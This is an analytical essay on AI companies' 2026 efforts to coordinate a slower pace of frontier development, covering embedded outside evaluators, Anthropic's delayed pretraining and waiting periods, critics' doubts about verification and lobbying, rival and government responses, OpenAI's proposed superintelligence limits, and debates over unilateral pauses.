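Rivals did follow Anthropic when it promised to admit outside evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei committed the company to hosting a team of independent evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could watch how the company worked as well as test its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. He thinks the evaluators are essential to any agreement on pace, because companies could not otherwise tell whether the others were keeping to it.

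Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei writes in his second essay that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

OpenAI's quick response fits what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Rivals adopt it because it helps them recruit, so the mechanism resembles the German solar subsidies more than a moral example. It works best for practices whose burden is small compared with the value of a good researcher. Hosting evaluators is such a practice, but months without training could leave a company with a worse model and make recruits less keen to join.

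In practice, evaluators have had less access than promised. In a review of Amodei's second essay, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies are doing good by letting evaluators in, but are not giving them everything an employee would have. Even a well-meaning company has trade secrets, and protecting them makes full access expensive and annoying.

Secrecy has also limited what outsiders can report. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

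A company that wants a binding rule has little excuse for resisting inspection, and by that standard Anthropic and OpenAI have done part of what they should. They could let evaluators confirm, for example, when a training run began, though they have no obligation to publish their model designs.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" rather than because of any particular incident. That makes this delay a better test of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses.

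Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, while smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The company has moved dozens of employees to safety and security and is moving over 100 more. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, so Amodei has some reason to call the delay very substantial. It looks smaller beside the speed at which Anthropic is moving. Suppose the company now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, and suppose that all improvement stopped for the six weeks. Over a full year it would still improve them about 1.8 times as fast as before:

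2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8.

Since other research is continuing, the real reduction is smaller than that.

When Anthropic trains a model that advances its abilities, it will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using that model to help develop a more powerful one. Researchers can examine the new model during the wait, and may use it for work on safety and security. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each model and cannot start on the next until the wait is over. It would build four models a year with no wait, three and a half with a 14-day wait, and between two and two and a half with a wait of 60 to 90 days. In reality researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait, so each of these reductions is an upper limit.

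This rule partly meets Jeremy Howard's demand that a company which fears self-improving AI should stop using its best model for its own frontier research. Anthropic has agreed to stop for two weeks, but it has not adopted his suggestion that everyone else should have access to the model.

The gap between 14 days and 60 makes sense if a company thinks it owes more under a common rule than alone. Such a company gives up a little by itself to show that the rule can work, and offers to give up much more if its rivals must do so too. Johnson defended a limited cut in personal emissions on similar grounds. A critic can still ask why Anthropic chose 14 days and not 30, since Amodei wrote of international competition that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage.

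### The case against taking the delay seriously

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case against the announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see training begin in January. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety work and may continue during the 14 days. The essay does not say that anyone will check. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 coming out on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares.

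As Scott Alexander argued about the 2023 letter, a company that delays gives something up only if it would have used the time, and outsiders cannot observe what it would have done. There is some evidence in Anthropic's case. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something.

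METR's study shows that a slowdown is much harder to verify than a start date. It estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the delay reduced the pace from 2 times to 1.8, a measurement that imprecise could not detect the change. An agreement on pace would therefore have to regulate things inspectors can observe, such as the dates of training runs or the computing power they use.

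Releasing new products is weaker evidence against Anthropic. The models released in the autumn were already trained, and Amodei had asked for slower improvement, not an end to sales. But revenue from those products pays for the next training run, so delaying training while selling as much as possible is one of the easier ways for a company to hold back.

Critics also point to Anthropic's share price, but it is almost no evidence of whether the delay was expensive. The shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, the day of the announcement, and closed at $106.45. If investors had thought the delay would do serious harm, one might have expected the price to fall. But the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which obliged funds that track those indexes to buy them. Tech Trenches, which put the rise that morning at about 7%, accepts that it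 cannot separate the effect of the announcement from that of the index change. Investors had also had time to allow for the delay, because the prospectus had disclosed it a month earlier, before the shares were listed.

Anthropic's timing also invites suspicion, because its public warnings have repeatedly come close to a product launch or a fundraising. The share sale in November raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record. But companies that release several models a year and raise money often will rarely be far from such an event, and Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

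OpenAI has at least postponed selling shares to the public, which Karpf said Amodei was not worried enough to do. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because the timing would be unwise, and that a private company could make decisions that did not serve its shareholders. ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* reports him saying that anyone who thinks money will prevent OpenAI from stopping misunderstands the company. The postponement may also have suited OpenAI for ordinary business reasons, so it is only moderate evidence of sincerity.

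The most damaging charge concerns Anthropic's lobbying. In mid-October, according to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on AI safety. Two days after the report, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change that provision. In his November essay, Amodei goes much further than the draft. He proposes letting regulators block training or deployment when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities, and leaving states mostly free to set stricter rules.

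Amodei may have changed his mind in six weeks, or the company may have thought that only a weak bill could pass. Either way, a party that says it would accept strong limits if they bound everyone should put those limits into the bill it promotes. Amodei anticipates part of this criticism in his essay, where he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". If that is right, outsiders should judge Anthropic more by what it does for the law than by its six weeks.

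The law Anthropic proposed would at least bind Anthropic itself. METR thought that about 80% of the company's acceleration probably came from its own use of AI, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would interfere with the main source of its speed. Smaller companies near the frontier would find testing and evaluators harder to afford, which is a reason to vary the requirements by company size.

### How rivals and governments answered

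Amodei's September essay asked for coordination in two stages, first among companies in democratic countries and then between their governments and authoritarian ones. Most of his competitors agreed in public. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*. Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported embedded evaluators, provided that a handful of organisations did not control the oversight.

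Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic, implying in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the industry did not need to slow down together. He mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security. On that view, each company can manage its own risks. But customers and researchers may move to whichever company takes the fewest precautions.

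Altman partly agreed with Zuckerberg. He said that no competitive pressure among American companies could justify recklessness, and that companies did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. He said OpenAI would prepare a written safety case before any training run that it expected to raise a model's abilities substantially. He added that the companies did not mean stopping when they talked about pace. If Altman is right about recklessness, competition excuses a company for going faster than it would like only if that pace is safe.

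David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the "you first" objection directly. If the companies really wanted to slow down, he wrote, they should do so without asking permission, and their demand for a framework that would let them coordinate could look like extortion. He had accused Anthropic a year earlier of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported. (Albergotti disagreed and thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere.)

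Sacks had a point about permission, since each company can delay a training run without breaking any law. But rivals who agree to limit their products may break competition law, which is one reason Amodei gives for needing the government's help. Sacks was also probably not asking for assurance. His president had just rejected a slowdown altogether, and someone who thinks warnings of danger are a sales tactic has no reason to join in when a company delays a model.

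Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding back China. Each described a slowdown that would benefit the other side. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* parodies such exchanges in a dialogue. The supporter proposes a pause that America and China would both observe and verify, and the opponent answers every time that America must not pause alone.

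The parody is somewhat unfair to Trump and the Global Times. Amodei's second stage would slow companies in democratic countries before China had agreed to anything, and he wants to keep limits on the chips China can buy. He relies on an American lead of 6 to 12 months to make this safe. Someone who thinks the lead is shorter could reasonably object, and a Chinese official could reasonably say that a plan that preserves the lead isn't shared restraint. Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with China is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He considers common tests before release harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still.

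On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither arrangement limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so each company is still tempted to race.

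Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* expresses doubt that voluntary measures can hold under such pressure. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists did agree on limits for DNA research, but they were not also trying to sell shares worth tens of billions of dollars.

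### OpenAI asks for a common limit

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, issued a statement proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and raise those limits as safety techniques improve. A company would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called on other developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

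Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had already written in 2023 that the public should decide democratically on the limits of such systems, as The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported. The new statement adds a complaint about holding back alone, which OpenAI says it has tried. The company says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

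OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI has started to publish how its own perplexity figures change over time, even though competitors could learn from them.

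OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different companies are hard to compare. One reason is that models divide text differently. Suppose one model predicts whole words with a perplexity of 16, while another divides every word into two pieces. If the second predicts the same text equally well, its perplexity will be 4, because two choices among four are as uncertain as one choice among 16. Companies could agree on a correction for this, but it is harder to correct for improvements that perplexity does not measure, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal software, so outsiders cannot check them.

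The larger gaps concern enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the statement does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without these details, OpenAI is free to decide that it has met its own conditions. Amodei's plan is stronger on enforcement because public agencies, or testers they license, could block a model, whereas OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies. Both plans would apply to the proposer's own company as well as to its competitors.

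OpenAI did not match Anthropic's six weeks in its statement. It had already paused in September and could say it had gone first. Anthropic could say the same about Mythos. Going first does little to build trust when every company can cite a sacrifice of its own and none can verify the others'.

### Would they stop if everyone did?

In March 2026, StopTheRace.ai announced a protest outside the offices of major AI companies to ask each of them to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Scott Alexander called this "a reasonable ask", but thought universal agreement so unlikely that the protests would mainly raise awareness. He noted that Anthropic had expressed interest, but that its new policy made no explicit commitment.

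In his review of Amodei's second essay, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar request, which he credits to Scott Alexander. He asks Amodei to say plainly whether he believes an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties, or whether he would oppose even that. Answering would require no sacrifice, so fear of competitors is no excuse for staying silent. An answer would also show whether a company refuses to stop alone because it fears its rivals or because it does not want to stop, which cannot be determined from its conduct.

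In his essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. A pause that included China would remove only the first reason. He therefore seems to want everyone to slow down together but nobody to stop, unless he comes to believe that safe AI is impossible. Because he has not proposed that everyone stop, the "you first" objection applies to him only on slowing down. It is fair to ask him to slow down first, and he has met a small part of that request.

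In November, people who want a pause argued about whether a careful company should stop alone. Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that it should, and argued against it. SURA holds that worried companies must stop and worried employees must resign even if they expect the race to continue without them. Alexander prefers a global pause, as Zvi makes clear in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. But he thinks the world probably won't get one, and that safety would then depend on careful companies being in the lead.

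Under the fallback he wants to preserve, those companies would build very powerful AI as early as possible, then use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is in practice the same plan as the one held by people who openly want to dominate, because both groups believe they are the good ones and must therefore get there first. The plans would differ at the end, when a careful company is supposed to hold its model back, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so for as long as the race lasted. Amodei denies that his Race to the Top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but admits that it works better for a company in the lead.

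Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Scott Alexander attacked a needlessly bad version of going first. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its research on more capable models and moves the staff to safety and products, so it does not have to dismiss them. The company defines the pause to suit its own organisation, which is easier than negotiating a definition with others, and invites rivals and governments to improve on it. If nobody follows, the company resumes training.

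This has the advantages of a temporary trial. Irving also argues that a company that promises to stop when others do must judge from ambiguous evidence whether they have, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Advocates of conditional promises tend to overlook this difficulty. Stopping first and watching the response may be simpler.

OpenAI and Anthropic tied their training pauses to progress on their own safety work and did not offer to stay stopped if a competitor joined, so rivals had no particular reason to respond. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closer than either company to making a conditional promise. He agreed informally and in principle to stop if everyone else did, and protesters left Google DeepMind off their route in March for that reason, although he had set no date and named no one to check that companies had stopped.
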